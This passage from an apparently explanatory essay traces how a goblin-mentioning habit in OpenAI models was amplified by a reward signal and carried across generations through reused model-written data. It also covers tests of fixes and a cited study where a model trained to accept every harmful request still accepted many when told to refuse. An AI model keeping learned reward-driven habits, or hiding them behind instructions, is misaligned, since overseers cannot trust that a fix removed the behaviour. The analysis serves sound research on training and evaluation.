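Suppose $a=0.8$, $b=0.2\%$ and the habit starts at zero. The first three generations then show it in 0.20%, 0.36% and 0.49% of their answers. If the developer reuses 100,000 answers each time, the number of supporting examples grows from 200 to about 490. If the developer then removes the reward, the next three generations still show the habit in 0.39%, 0.31% and 0.25% of their answers. The last of these still mentions goblins more often than the first model trained with the reward. If $a$ were 1 or more, the habit would never fade, even without the reward.

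The support set therefore changes over time. For the first generation, removing the reward signal is enough to prevent the habit. For the fourth, removing only the reward signal leaves the habit at 0.39%, and removing only the reused examples leaves it at 0.20%. If the habit counts as present above 0.1%, the developer has to remove both. Either one is enough to keep the habit above that threshold, so removing them one at a time understates the importance of both, as it does with near-duplicates.

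GPT-5.5 seems to be an example of this. OpenAI never launched it with the Nerdy personality, yet it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI left Nerdy responses out of the comparison. However, its training began before OpenAI found the cause, and OpenAI doesn't say whether that training included the Nerdy reward. The reused examples alone may have produced the habit, or the Nerdy reward may still have been acting on the model.

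A developer could make such cases easier to trace by recording which model wrote each training example and which reward signals that model had trained on. After finding a faulty signal, the developer could remove every example written by a model that had trained on it. This would catch tics that nobody had noticed, which a filter for particular words would miss, but it could also remove a lot of useful data.

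### Checking whether the fix held

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. If Nerdy users' conversations had mentioned goblins at the same rate as everyone else's, the total would have fallen by about two-thirds. Retiring Nerdy removed the prompt that brought out most of the goblins, but it didn't change what the model had learned. For future training, OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered out data containing creature words.

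Bhalla and colleagues tested similar remedies on a model they had deliberately trained to mention goblins. They rewrote the answers to 5% of the supervised fine-tuning prompts for Llama-3.1-8B and created new comparisons for 5% of the DPO prompts. The model then discussed goblins in half of its answers on one set of test prompts. Subtracting a score for the trait from the reward substantially reduced the trait. So did leaving out the words that expressed it, although this worked less well for diffuse traits such as cheerfulness. OpenAI's filter may likewise have removed the creatures but left other effects of the same playful style.

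GPT-5.5 was too far along for these changes, so OpenAI told it in Codex's instructions to avoid mentioning creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Willison (2026) published the wording the day before OpenAI explained the cause. An instruction like this can hide a habit without removing it. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained a model to accept every harmful request. An explicit instruction to refuse lowered its acceptance rate to 26%, compared with 0% for the original model. A fair test of the goblin fix must therefore omit the instruction, and OpenAI published a command that does this in Codex.

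The test also needs suitable prompts and enough answers. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes several quick tests of models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. When asked without a system prompt for a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" in eight of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in none. GPT-5.5 also mentioned no goblins in ten answers about fantasy and adventure. The author took these results as evidence that preference training was not the cause, but OpenAI's account soon contradicted that conclusion.

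A one-word answer leaves no room for a metaphor, and ten answers are too few to detect a rare habit. If 1% of answers mentioned goblins, ten answers would contain none 90% of the time, and you would need about 300 for a 95% chance of seeing one. The tests also used high reasoning settings. LMArena found a clear rise in creature words in its own GPT-5.5 traffic, where no instruction suppressed them. Techflie's *OpenAI really really really wants GPT 5.5 to stop randomly talking about gremlins and goblins* (2026) reports that the rise was most noticeable outside the high-thinking mode. It also quotes an OpenAI engineer who replied to one example, "I thought we fixed this sorry."

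No published count appears to show whether the later fix held in models after GPT-5.5. Even if those models rarely mention goblins, their low rate would not show which change was responsible, because OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data together. Separating the two effects would require training four versions of the model: with both the reward and the creature examples, with only the reward, with only the examples, and with neither. If the habit disappeared only in the last version, either cause would have been enough to sustain it.
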